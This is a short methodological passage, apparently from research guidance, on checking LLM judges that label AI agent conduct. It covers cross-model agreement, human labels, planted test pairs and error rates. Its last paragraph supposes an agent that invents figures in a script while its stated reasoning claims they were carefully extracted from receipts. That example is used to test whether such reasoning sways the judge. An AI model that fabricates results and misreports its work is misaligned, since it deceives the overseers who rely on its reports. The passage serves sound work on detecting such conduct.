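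Several language models, preferably from different companies, should label the same items. The study should report their agreement item by item, at the level of detail its main claim uses, since high agreement on ten broad actions doesn't support a claim about 120 categories. At least two people should also label a sample, working from the files rather than the agent's summary. Their agreement with each other shows how much agreement one can reasonably expect from the models.

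Researchers can test the judge on planted pairs, for which they already know the correct answers. Some pairs should describe the same method in different words, and the judge should match them. Others should look almost identical but differ in a way that matters, such as the source of the figures. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on thirty pairs, its error rate could still be nearly 10 percent, so a study of rare misconduct needs more pairs. Researchers should also rerun the test whenever the provider changes the model.

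A useful variation is to keep the agent's actions the same and change only its stated reasoning. The judge would see the script with invented figures twice, once with reasoning that admits the figures were invented and once with reasoning that describes carefully extracting them from the receipts. If the label changes, the stated reasoning influenced the judge.
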